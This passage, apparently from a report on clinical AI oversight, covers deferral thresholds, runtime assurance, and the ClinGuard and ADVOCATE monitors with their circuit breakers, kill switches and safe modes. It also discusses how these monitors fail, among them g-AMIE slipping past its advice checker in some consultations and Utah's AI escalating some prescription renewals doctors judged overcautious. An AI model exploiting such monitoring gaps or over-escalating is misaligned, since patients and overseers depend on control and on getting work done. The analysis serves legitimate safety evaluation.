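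Even correct rejections add to specialists' work. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If a fifth of them had to see a specialist because of a poor image, each of the 200 specialists would have 2,700 extra patients a year, on top of those with signs of disease.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Beede's team made deferral much less burdensome without changing the rule for when to defer. They changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel, and some patients turned out not to need the trip.

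Retaking a poor photograph may cost even less. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* reports a test in which software checked the quality of 5,176 images from 1,294 older patients as staff took them. It flagged 1,487 (28.7%) as inadequate. Staff retook each of these once, and 1,065 of the new images were good enough, which left 8% of the 5,176 inadequate. A sensible order would be to retake the photograph, then ask a specialist to review it remotely, and send the patient to another clinic only if both fail.

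The German study of IDx-DR suggested that training staff may also reduce deferrals. MDedge reports a study in which 42.5% of the photographs that medical assistants took in primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics with a trained photographer.

*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* treats the Thai rollout as one the developer should not have launched, because it made care worse. This seems too harsh. The patients had agreed to take part in a supervised study, the alternative could take 10 weeks, and the study found problems that testing accuracy alone would have missed.

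### When reviewers have too many cases

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many unnecessary alarms. It undermines the cost rule, which assumes the clinician's error rate is fixed, because each extra deferral can make the clinician worse at handling all the others.

Suppose that an AI handles 1,000 cases. It is 99% likely to be right about 700 of them, 92% about 200, and 75% about 100. With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 2, the results are:

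| Policy | Clinicians' error rate | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | n/a | 48 | 4,800 |
| Defer the 100 least certain cases | 5% | 28 | 3,000 |
| Defer the 300 least certain cases | 5% | 22 | 2,800 |
| Defer 300, and clinicians tire | 8% | 31 | 3,700 |

Under the rule, clinicians would review all 300 cases, because 92% is just below the 93% threshold. This is the best policy if the clinicians stay as accurate as before. But if the extra work raises their error rate above about 5.7%, deferring only 100 would be better. Reviewing the 200 borderline cases helps little, and the added fatigue leads to more errors on the 100 cases that most need review.

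A hospital can allow for this by setting a higher review cost when its reviewers are busier. Raising the cost from 2 to 10 lowers the threshold to 85%, so borderline cases stay with the AI. The hospital could raise the cost until the expected number of deferrals matches the number staff can review properly.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument by a scholar named Price that reviewers tend to have the least time where funding is poor. A deferral threshold that works in a large teaching hospital may therefore send a small clinic more cases than it can review, even if both use the same AI and see similar patients.

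### Who gets less benefit from deferral

Deferral can raise average accuracy while doing little for the patients the AI most often gets wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then often misses effusions in patients who have no tube, and they most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

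Selective prediction helps a group only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Here the model may confidently report no effusion because the X-ray shows no tube. As the model abstained on more X-rays, its accuracy on the rest rose on average, but for the worst-off group it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst-off group's accuracy fell steadily. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next group's rose from 77% to 95%.

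Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the model kept. A hospital also cares about what happens to the others. An invented example includes both, assuming that clinicians are wrong about 5% of deferred patients:

| | Most patients | Effusion without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| AI's errors without deferral | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Patients deferred | 270 | 20 |
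| AI's errors among patients it keeps | 15 of 630 (2.4%) | 26 of 80 (32.5%) |
| Errors after clinicians' review | about 29 (3.2%) | 27 (27%) |

The AI is confident in most of its mistakes about patients with an untreated effusion, so the monitor defers only 20% of them, compared with 30% of other patients. Deferral benefits both groups, but the gap between their error rates grows from 20 percentage points to almost 24.

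Jones and colleagues tried to fix this by making the model equally accurate across groups before adding any deferral. They used a training method called group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the worst results. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels for the training data, and a hospital can't use it on a product it has bought. But the hospital can check a random sample of the cases that the AI decided alone and compare error rates between groups. If the AI does badly on one group and staff can recognise its members in advance, the monitor could defer all of their cases. That wouldn't work for patients with untreated effusions, because recognising them is the task the AI has failed at.

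Deferral should also take clinicians' own biases into account. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. In training, they penalized differences between groups in the final error rates, measured after the doctor has decided. This is the right measure, but it requires data on clinicians' errors by group, which hospitals seldom have. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that a single reviewer may not notice harm to people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Only a comparison across many cases would reveal it.

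### Does the clinician do any better?

Deferral helps only if the person who receives the case is more likely to be right than the AI, and specialists sometimes aren't. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the software's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. If the specialists had always had the final word, more disease would have been missed. It would be safer to let a specialist add a referral freely but require a second opinion to cancel one.

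This comparison covers photographs in general. A specialist might be more accurate than the software on the images a monitor would defer, or when examining the patient in person. A hospital therefore has to measure clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases, because their average accuracy includes many easy ones. If clinicians are wrong about 30% of the faint bleeds a monitor sends them, the AI should decide such cases whenever it is more than 68% likely to be right.

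The clinician's advantage is even less certain with language models, as the NOHARM study of physicians with AI assistance suggested. But BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cautions that studies of complex reasoning tasks don't reflect the full range of clinical work. Deferral makes most sense when a clinician could supply the missing information by examining the patient, telephoning a relative or noticing that the record is wrong, and less sense when the clinician and the AI would both work from the same text.

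Showing clinicians the AI's doubtful answer beside a deferred case risks automation bias, although according to the liver study, senior radiologists may instead prefer their own judgement. CoDoC avoids both problems by sending deferred cases through the usual process without the AI's opinion, but the clinician then loses a possible clue, such as a faint shadow that the AI has marked. One compromise would be to reveal the AI's answer only after the clinician has recorded their own. The deferral message should also give the reason for the deferral if the monitor provides one, since "this camera is untested" calls for a different response from "the models disagree".

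Explanations alone are not enough, partly because many clinicians are unfamiliar with AI, as Price points out. He expects medical schools to improve this over time but thinks automation bias will persist.

In a 2026 commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that review protects patients only if clinicians know enough about the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it, and are able to intervene. Hospitals should plan for these conditions from when they buy a system until they retire it. The commentary doesn't test this framework, but each condition affects the cost rule. Lack of knowledge or time raises the clinician's error rate. A clinician who lacks authority or the means to intervene can't change the outcome, so the hospital pays for a review that has no benefit.

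The nurses in Thailand had little time, and under the original protocol they couldn't cancel a referral they thought unnecessary. The revised protocol gave that decision to eye specialists, who had the patient's records and could spare the patient the journey.

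## What should the system still do once the monitor has lost confidence in it?

Deferring a case takes one decision away from the AI but lets it carry on with the rest of its work. That isn't enough when a fault affects many cases, such as when a software update makes an agent overlook kidney results. The hospital then has to decide how much of the AI to leave running. Switching everything off is simplest, but patients may depend on the parts that still work.

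### An order of responses

A hospital has six main options, which the table lists from mildest to most severe. The table also suggests what evidence would justify each option and who could restore normal operation. This is one reasonable arrangement, not an established standard.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Who may restore normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a warning | A case looks unusual, but the AI has done well on similar ones | Nobody needs to, since the warning covers one case |
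| Withhold the answer | The case falls outside the validated domain, or is of a kind the AI often gets wrong | The clinician decides the case, and the next one proceeds as usual |
| Require sign-off | Errors or near misses have risen and nobody knows why | The clinical lead, after reviewing a sample of cases |
| Remove some functions | The errors involve one task, drug or group of patients | The clinical lead, after a test of that function |
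| Advice only | The errors affect several functions | The hospital's AI committee, after a period in shadow mode |
| Stop | The AI has caused serious harm, its advice is misleading, or the monitor itself has failed | The committee, after a repair and a new period in shadow mode |

Requiring sign-off and moving to advice only differ in who writes the order. With sign-off, the agent still prepares a complete order, which a clinician can approve with one click. In advice-only mode, the agent loses access to the ordering system, so the clinician has to write the order. This takes longer but makes absent-minded approval less likely.

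A hospital doesn't have to work through the options in order. If an agent sends one patient's prescription to another patient, staff should stop the agent at once. An alarm about input data alone rarely justifies more than a warning and a closer look, because the data can change without making the system less accurate.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar scale for new systems, which move up it instead of down. At first the AI only flags problems. Later it may make recommendations that people review, and finally act by itself within narrow limits. Each step requires evidence of safe and stable behaviour. The framework is a proposal, but this rule applies equally well to a system that has lost its monitor's confidence, which should have to meet the same requirement before it regains authority.

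Software should be able to reduce an AI's authority, but only people should be able to restore it, because restoring it by mistake can injure somebody, while reducing it by mistake takes up some staff time. The standard for restoring authority should also be stricter than the one for removing it. If a hospital requires sign-off whenever clinicians reject more than 10% of an agent's proposals, and lifts the requirement as soon as the figure drops to 9.9%, the requirement could switch on and off every few days. Keeping it in place until the figure has stayed below 5% for two weeks would prevent this.

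### Runtime assurance

The idea of falling back on something simpler comes from control engineering, where it is called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The machine normally runs under a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify fully. If a monitor detects that the machine is approaching a dangerous state, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over.

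The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose that complex software drives a car, and that the simple controller can only brake. If v is the speed, a the braking rate, and T the time between checks, the monitor must switch when the distance to an obstacle falls to:

d = v² / 2a + vT

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a check every half second, d is 40 + 10, or 50 metres. A monitor that waited until 30 metres would detect the danger correctly but too late for the brakes to prevent a collision.

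Deferring to a clinician is a safe fallback only if the clinician can act before the patient comes to harm. If a patient could come to harm in two hours, and it takes 20 minutes to detect the problem, 10 to reach a doctor and 30 for the doctor to act, there is an hour to spare. If the doctor is asleep at home and takes three hours to respond, there is no safe fallback, however good the monitor is.

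The trusted controller is also harder to identify. The usual choice is a clinician, but clinicians are neither simple nor always available, and nobody can verify them the way engineers verify braking software. Zabolotnii and colleagues would build the whole system around a core of fixed clinical rules, which behave predictably and are easier to audit. Such rules are closer to the Simplex idea, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw. The simplest fallback is to leave every treatment unchanged. That is usually fine for a few days in a stable patient, but not in one whose lungs are filling with fluid. In the NOHARM benchmark, doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

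A hospital needs a different fallback for each function. Radiologists can go back to reading brain scans in the order they arrive. For an agent that adjusts heart drugs, a sensible fallback might be to keep doses unchanged and provide a fixed list of emergency symptoms and a staffed phone line.

### ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for automatically reducing an agent's authority. The group, based mainly at Duke University, designed it to supervise language-model agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. The agent can only propose actions. ClinGuard checks each proposal against written rules. If the proposal passes, ClinGuard carries it out through a connection that has only the permissions the action needs.

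Every proposal has to pass five gates:

1. The agent has permission to perform this action and see these data.
2. Every claim points to a source in the record.
3. The action meets the hospital's rules, including any prerequisites.
4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. The action has a risk level, a responsible person and any signatures it needs.

ClinGuard stops at the first gate that a proposal fails. Its possible verdicts are approve, revise, veto and escalate. If an agent proposes sending a referral to a nursing facility without a screening form that the patient needs, ClinGuard returns the proposal for revision and identifies the missing form. It vetoes a prohibited action and escalates it to a person. If it can't resolve an uncertainty, it may return the proposal for revision or escalate the case, but it can never approve the proposal.

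ClinGuard gives the agent one of three levels of authority. At level 0 the agent works in shadow mode, at level 1 a person must approve each action, and at level 2 it may carry out certain low-risk administrative tasks by itself. ClinGuard sets the level separately for each type of task, version of the rules and hospital unit, so a fault in referrals needn't affect appointment booking. Prescriptions and other high-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them, even when everything is working well.

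A circuit breaker lowers the system's level of autonomy if near misses, delays or differences between patient groups exceed a limit. Some signals, such as a cluster of vetoes or a missing acknowledgement, can trigger it within seconds and stop an action already under way. Others, such as drift, emerge only over many cases and affect only future actions. A kill switch also shuts down a whole type of task.

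ClinGuard also checks whether the monitor and the agent have begun to agree suspiciously often. It calculates the entropy of recent verdicts:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the share of proposals that receive verdict v. If ClinGuard approves 90% of proposals and vetoes 10%, H is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If it approves everything, H is 0. A large departure from the unit's usual H triggers a review. But H would also be 0.33 if ClinGuard approved 10% and vetoed 90%, so staff need to see the counts as well. A separate limit on the veto rate covers this case.

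The evidence comes only from retrospective and synthetic records. In one test, the Duke group introduced five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy or out-of-date patient data, into each of 200 proposals based on synthetic patients. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults. It caught at least 99% of four kinds but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites, largely because the original proposals already lacked a required document, which made the added fault hard to count. On 500 faults in proposals based on real hospital records, it caught 87.4%. The group derived the faults from the same rules that ClinGuard enforces, so these results show that the checks work as written, but not how many naturally occurring errors ClinGuard would catch.

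A more concerning result is that ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposed actions in a test, partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information. Only about a fifth of the cases it sent to people involved a violation serious enough to block the action. It might approve many more with live hospital data, but nobody knows yet how often it would hold up good proposals. Wu, Nagori and colleagues plan a randomised trial at Duke and do not yet claim that ClinGuard improves safety or saves work. Three of them have applied for a patent on the method.

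### The hard stop and safe mode in ADVOCATE

ClinGuard leaves high-risk orders to clinicians, but the treating agents in ADVOCATE will change some heart patients' prescriptions on their own. If a treating agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisory agent must be able to trigger a hard stop and switch it to safe mode. ARPA-H also requires the teams to develop an open protocol that lets the supervisory agent change the treating agent's settings directly in less than a tenth of a second. By the end of the second year, the health systems must also have automated controls that respond to the supervisory agent.

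ARPA-H's technical description doesn't define safe mode, and none of the supervisory agent's numerical targets measures whether it switches modes at the right time. If the monitored agent's reasoning has failed, it seems wrong for safe mode to remove only the functions that the FDA regulates, such as changing prescriptions, even though that would be easy to implement. The agent would still offer nutrition support, virtual physical therapy and help with finding care, and bad advice about salt and fluids can also put a heart failure patient in hospital.

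Restricting an agent to giving advice is safe when the recipient can judge that advice. A cardiologist can recognise a poor suggestion, but many patients can't. A better safe mode would stop the agent from giving patients individual advice. The agent could still send appointment reminders, record symptoms and readings, repeat fixed emergency instructions, and connect the patient to a person.

### An agent that takes histories but gives no advice

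Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an agent with almost exactly these restrictions. The agent, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical conversation agent AMIE. It asks patients about their symptoms and history but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. Before each message goes out, a second agent checks it for individual medical advice and can rewrite it up to three times. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then edits both and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

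The study was a randomised simulation in which actors played patients in 60 text consultations. For comparison, primary care doctors with little experience, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, worked under the same restrictions:

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
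| Correct leading diagnosis, after review | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient messages that the reviewing doctor accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, which suggests a restricted agent can still save clinicians a good deal of work. The comparison with human clinicians is less informative because they weren't used to consulting by text or withholding advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates their ability.

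The results also show two weaknesses in this kind of degraded mode. First, g-AMIE gave individual advice in 6 of the 60 consultations, despite the second agent. Restricting what an agent says depends on software recognising forbidden sentences, so it will sometimes fail. Removing the agent's access to the prescribing system is more reliable. Second, g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, although this was more than either group of clinicians covered. If the note doesn't mention chest pain, the doctor reading it can't tell whether the patient has none or wasn't asked.

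Sign-off wasn't a strong safeguard either. In 93.3% of the scenarios, the reviewing doctors' edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. Independent experts approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was often because the doctor hadn't edited the notes appropriately. The study also didn't test a sudden switch to these restrictions. g-AMIE worked under them from the start, whereas an agent entering safe mode would have to stop giving advice to patients who had come to expect it.

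### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing restricted operation with real patients. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews clinicians' existing prescriptions. The state waived the laws that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The AI checks the patient's prescription history and asks about side effects and changes in health. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug or change a dose.

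*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes the launch rules for a pilot that covered 190 common drugs and excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The AI had to escalate uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors would also review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI would handle that class alone.

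In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as:

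| | Doctor saw no need for more caution | Doctor wanted more caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated the request | 87 | 193 |

By the doctors' standard, the AI escalated about three-quarters of the requests that needed it (193 of 258). Without the doctors' review, 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests would have gone ahead without a check that a doctor wanted. Many of those renewals might have been harmless, but the doctors relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could also have missed problems it never asked about.

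A review of 250 prescriptions is also a fairly weak test of safety. If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 250 cases, that is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. The number of cases reviewers check matters less than what they find, so a hospital or state should set a maximum error rate as well as a minimum number of cases.

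Utah has been more cautious than the launch rules implied. In April, its Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription can require a new clinical assessment. The state replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation during the first phase, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that they were still doing so in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

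Newer pilots in Utah reduce review in smaller steps. Nolla Health's app prescribes eight topical acne treatments. A doctor checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 in a weekly review afterwards, and then at least 10% once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar plan for August AI, which will renew long-term prescriptions. HealthDay adds that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Each stage could also serve as a degraded mode. If a doctor found a serious error in a monthly check, the company could return to reviewing every prescription in advance, provided it still had doctors available.

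### When stopping is unsafe

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients. The pause was probably fairly safe because nurses and doctors had never stopped looking for sepsis themselves, and the model had rarely flagged a case they were not already treating.

An agent that has taken over a task completely is much harder to switch off. Suppose an agent manages 500 heart failure patients and checks each of them every two weeks. If it stops on a Friday, the clinic has to make 250 checks the next week. At 10 minutes each, that is about 42 hours, or more than one full-time nurse. If the agent could still take histories and this saved 40% of the time, as in the g-AMIE study, the clinic would need about 25 hours. A partial shutdown may therefore be safer than a complete one, even if the agent's histories are imperfect.

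At night there may be nobody to take over from the agent. Staff may also be out of practice, since a nurse who hasn't adjusted a heart drug for two years will probably be slower and less sure of the dose. Clinics could reduce this risk by having staff manage a few patients without the agent every week, and by rehearsing a shutdown, as hospitals do for power cuts. Both measures would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

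The monitor can also cause a shutdown by failing. If ClinGuard can't write to its log or confirm which rules apply, it authorises no further actions, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents unchecked actions, but a network fault could halt every referral in the hospital. Wu, Nagori and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would need a contingency plan.

### A handover at night

In the earlier example, the treating agent wants to double the spironolactone dose of a patient with swollen ankles. At 11:40 pm she reports that she has gained two kilograms in three days and is breathless when she lies flat. Her last potassium result, from nine days earlier, was already slightly high. The supervisory agent blocks the new dose. It also switches the treating agent to safe mode, because the treating agent has overlooked blood results in two other patients that evening.

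The patient still needs help tonight. A handover could run as follows, although each clinic would have to set its own times:

| Time | Who receives it | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|
| 11:41 pm | Patient | A fixed message telling her not to change her tablets, that a clinician will phone by 12:10 am, and to call an ambulance if she has chest pain, faints or becomes breathless at rest |
| 11:42 pm | Clinician on call | Her name, date of birth, address and phone number; the problem in one sentence; the deadline for phoning her; and whether any order has already gone out |
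| 11:42 pm | Clinician on call, in an attached note | Her symptoms and when they began; her drugs, doses and recent changes; her weight, blood pressure, potassium and kidney function, each with its date; the blocked proposal and the reason for blocking it |
| 11:55 pm | Second clinician | The same information, if the first has not acknowledged it |
| 12:10 am | Patient | The phone call or, if nobody is available, an instruction to go to an emergency department |
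| 8:00 am | Heart failure team | The result of the call, the full conversation, any tests she needs, and a list of other patients whose doses the agent has recently changed |

The deadline for acknowledging the alert is essential, because an alert that nobody reads doesn't hand over the patient's care. Under ClinGuard's rules for nursing facility referrals, the software similarly alerts a case manager if the facility doesn't acknowledge a referral within four hours. Four hours would be far too long for this patient, and half an hour is reasonable only while she is comfortable sitting up. If she reports breathlessness at rest, the agent should tell her to call an ambulance without waiting for the clinician.

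The attached note should separate facts from the agent's conclusions, since the agent's reasoning is now in doubt. The ten doctors who helped design g-AMIE's review screen preferred a standard medical format that does this, listing what the patient reports, then measurements and test results, then the assessment and the plan. They also wanted the original conversation alongside it so they could check the summary. The note should say "not asked" wherever the agent skipped a question. It should also be short, because doctors often cut g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting long justifications for a diagnosis.

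### Restoring normal operation

The clinician on call can decide how to treat this patient but shouldn't switch the agent back on, because one case can't show why the agent overlooked three patients' blood results or whether it will do so again. The developer first has to find and fix the cause. Somebody independent of the developer should then test the repaired agent on stored cases, including the three it got wrong.

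Wu, Nagori and colleagues propose a similar procedure for changes to ClinGuard's own rules. Staff rerun stored cases and examine the actions that the new version would newly block or newly allow. The system then runs in shadow mode, and clinicians who didn't write the rules judge a sample of its decisions. The Duke group suggests a few hundred cases for each type of task and unit as a working minimum, but hasn't validated that number. By the earlier calculation, 300 cases without a serious error would still be compatible with a 1% error rate.

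An agent that has stopped completely produces no new evidence that it has recovered. In shadow mode, it can still propose doses for current patients while clinicians choose the real ones, and the team can compare the two. If the results are good, the agent could move to sign-off for a few weeks before it acts alone again.

The agent also needs up-to-date information on each patient before it resumes. During the shutdown, a doctor may have changed a dose by phone, or a hospital may have started a new drug. An agent that continued from its last conversation could undo those changes. ClinGuard rejects any proposal based on an outdated copy of the record, but this check works only if someone has entered the changes, including those made by phone.

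## How can a monitor be shown to work, and who is responsible for it?

If an agent has overlooked blood results, somebody has to test it before it is used again. The monitor that stopped it needs testing too, which is harder because its ability to catch errors can be tested only on cases that the primary system gets wrong, and a good primary system produces few of them.

### Ways to test a monitor

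The quickest method is to insert known failures. Researchers take stored cases, make the primary system's answer wrong in a chosen way, and count how many of the errors the monitor catches. For an agent that adjusts heart drugs, they might double a correct dose or base a proposal on last year's potassium result. They can create thousands of failures and know the right answer to each, but the result applies only to the kinds of failure they thought of. Suppose 80% of an agent's real errors resemble the inserted ones, and the monitor catches all of these but only half of the others. The monitor will catch every error in the test but miss 10% of the agent's real errors. Errors the agent has made in real use make better test cases. Evaluators should keep them from the monitor's developers, who might otherwise tune the monitor to catch them.

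Simulated shifts are more useful for monitors that look for drift. Researchers replay stored records and change them from a chosen date, for instance by deleting a quarter of the blood tests. Because they know when the change began, they can measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. They can also replay the unchanged records to count false alarms, and add a harmless change to see whether it triggers an alarm. Simulations are limited because real changes rarely come one at a time, as the Pennsylvania cancer clinics found during the pandemic.

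Running the monitor in shadow mode gives a realistic false alarm rate and reveals practical faults, such as blood results that arrive after the monitor has run. Kadoury and colleagues require every model on their hospital platform to pass this stage before clinicians see its output. Before that stage, their audit found that the heart ultrasound models couldn't run properly because files were missing, including the part that recognises which view of the heart an image shows. Missing files could also disable a monitor.

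Shadow mode can't show whether staff would read the warnings or act on them. It also creates an ethical problem if the monitor detects a tenfold overdose but the care team can't see the warning. A hospital could have a clinician outside the care team check the most serious warnings immediately and intervene where necessary.

Only a prospective comparison can show whether patients do better with the monitor than without it. Randomising whole wards is usually better than randomising individual patients, because a doctor who learns from a warning about one patient may treat the next one differently. The trial would have to be large. If serious errors affected 0.6% of patients without the monitor and 0.3% with it, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 7,800 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one error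 in ten caused harm and the trial counted harm instead, it would need about 78,000 in each group. Randomising wards would increase both numbers. Neither ClinGuard nor Stanford's bleed monitor has been through such a trial yet.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose that a monitor misses a share m of the primary system's failures. The chance that it catches all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper bound on m is the value that would make this result only 5% likely:

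(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore requires the monitor to catch about 300 failures without missing one. If the primary system fails in 1% of cases, finding 300 failures takes about 30,000 cases. Clinicians must establish the right answer for every case, because otherwise nobody knows which of the cases without a warning were failures.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no misses | Cases if the primary system fails in 3% | Cases if it fails in 1% |
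|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

At ten minutes a case, adjudicating 30,000 cases would take one clinician 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. These figures are minimums because they assume the monitor misses no failures. If it misses one, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 474 failures instead of 300. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of catching all 300, so a hospital that planned for exactly 300 would probably fail to show that this monitor's miss rate is below 1%.

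The test needs more cases when the primary system is better, because there are fewer errors for the monitor to detect. Stanford's test of its bleed monitor had plenty of errors only because the commercial product missed so many bleeds.

As when checking for drift, a hospital can save work by reviewing only a random tenth of the cases without a warning. Suppose the monitor flags 300 failures and 1,485 false alarms among 30,000 cases. Clinicians review all 1,785 flagged cases and 2,822 of the 28,215 others, and find no missed failures. This is 85% less work than reviewing every case, but by the same rule about 0.1% of the cases without a warning, or 30, could still be failures. The monitor could then have missed 30 of 330 failures, or about 9%. Sampling can reveal that a monitor is poor, but showing that it misses very few failures requires many more reviews.

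The 3/n rule also assumes the failures are independent. If all 300 come from five software faults, the test shows only that the monitor can recognise those five. By the exact formula, it could still miss up to 45% of other faults.

### ADVOCATE's outside evaluation

ARPA-H has contracted the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the ADVOCATE agents. The laboratory will run two studies of two months each. Counting from the awards in September 2026, they would begin around June 2027 and June 2028.

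The first study uses simulated patients, and the second compares the treating agents with cardiologists. ARPA-H's call is inconsistent about whether the agents' users in the second study will be real patients or people acting as patients. The laboratory must also test the agents on unusual cases to find their limits, and will help the health systems and ARPA-H refine the measures of success. ARPA-H then decides which teams continue, taking into account its own technical assessment and the money available.

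Comparing a treating agent with cardiologists provides little evidence about the supervisory agent, which can only be tested if there are errors for it to catch. Suppose the supervisory agent's 95% target refers to sensitivity, and it actually misses 3% of serious errors. To have an 80% chance of showing that the miss rate is below 5%, the laboratory would need about 630 serious errors. If 3% of the treating agent's actions contain one, the laboratory would have to adjudicate about 21,000 actions, which is a lot for a two-month study. It will probably have to insert errors, and the result will then depend on how realistic they are.

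The final phase compares the treating agent with usual care on hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. All the patients who get the treating agent also get the supervisory agent, so a good result could mean that the supervisory agent caught many errors or that there were few to catch. Kaiser Permanente plans pragmatic trials, which test a treatment under everyday conditions, but their results will be ambiguous in the same way if they compare the same two groups.

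A health system could directly test whether clinicians can safely stop approving every action the treating agent takes by assigning some patients to the supervisory agent and others to clinicians who still approve each action. A comparison group with no supervision would be unsafe. The trial should also record which version of each agent handled each action, because ARPA-H wants both agents to receive remote updates based on feedback during this phase.

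### What FDA qualification would certify

Stanford must develop the supervisory agent so that the FDA can qualify it as a Medical Device Development Tool. The qualification programme is voluntary and covers tools that companies use to evaluate medical devices, such as a questionnaire that measures how severe a patient's symptoms are. ARPA-H hopes that qualification will make the supervisory agent the industry's standard tool for monitoring clinical agents. Data from the Johns Hopkins studies can support the application.

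According to the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, the agency decides whether a tool can produce "scientifically plausible measurements" in a specified context of use. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Proposal Submission Content* explains that this context covers what the tool measures, how people should use it and its main limitations. Once a tool qualifies, FDA reviewers can rely on its results in that context without rechecking its suitability. If Stanford's agent qualified for measuring serious errors in heart failure treatment, Tempus could submit that agent's measurements to the FDA as evidence about its own treating agent.

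Qualification would not mean that Tempus's agent was safe, since a sound measurement can reveal a high error rate. It would also not apply to a diabetes agent unless the context of use included one. ARPA-H requires a supervisory agent that works for any disease, but the broader the context of use Stanford requests, the more kinds of error it will have to test.

A supervisory agent could accurately estimate a treating agent's error rate for a regulator from a few thousand stored actions, yet be too slow to block a prescription in time. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a supervisory agent qualified as a measuring tool can safely control treatment. Controlling treatment may need separate authorisation or be covered by the treating agent's.

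### What regulators require and propose

The US FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on the market. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, reports that the agency has said this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

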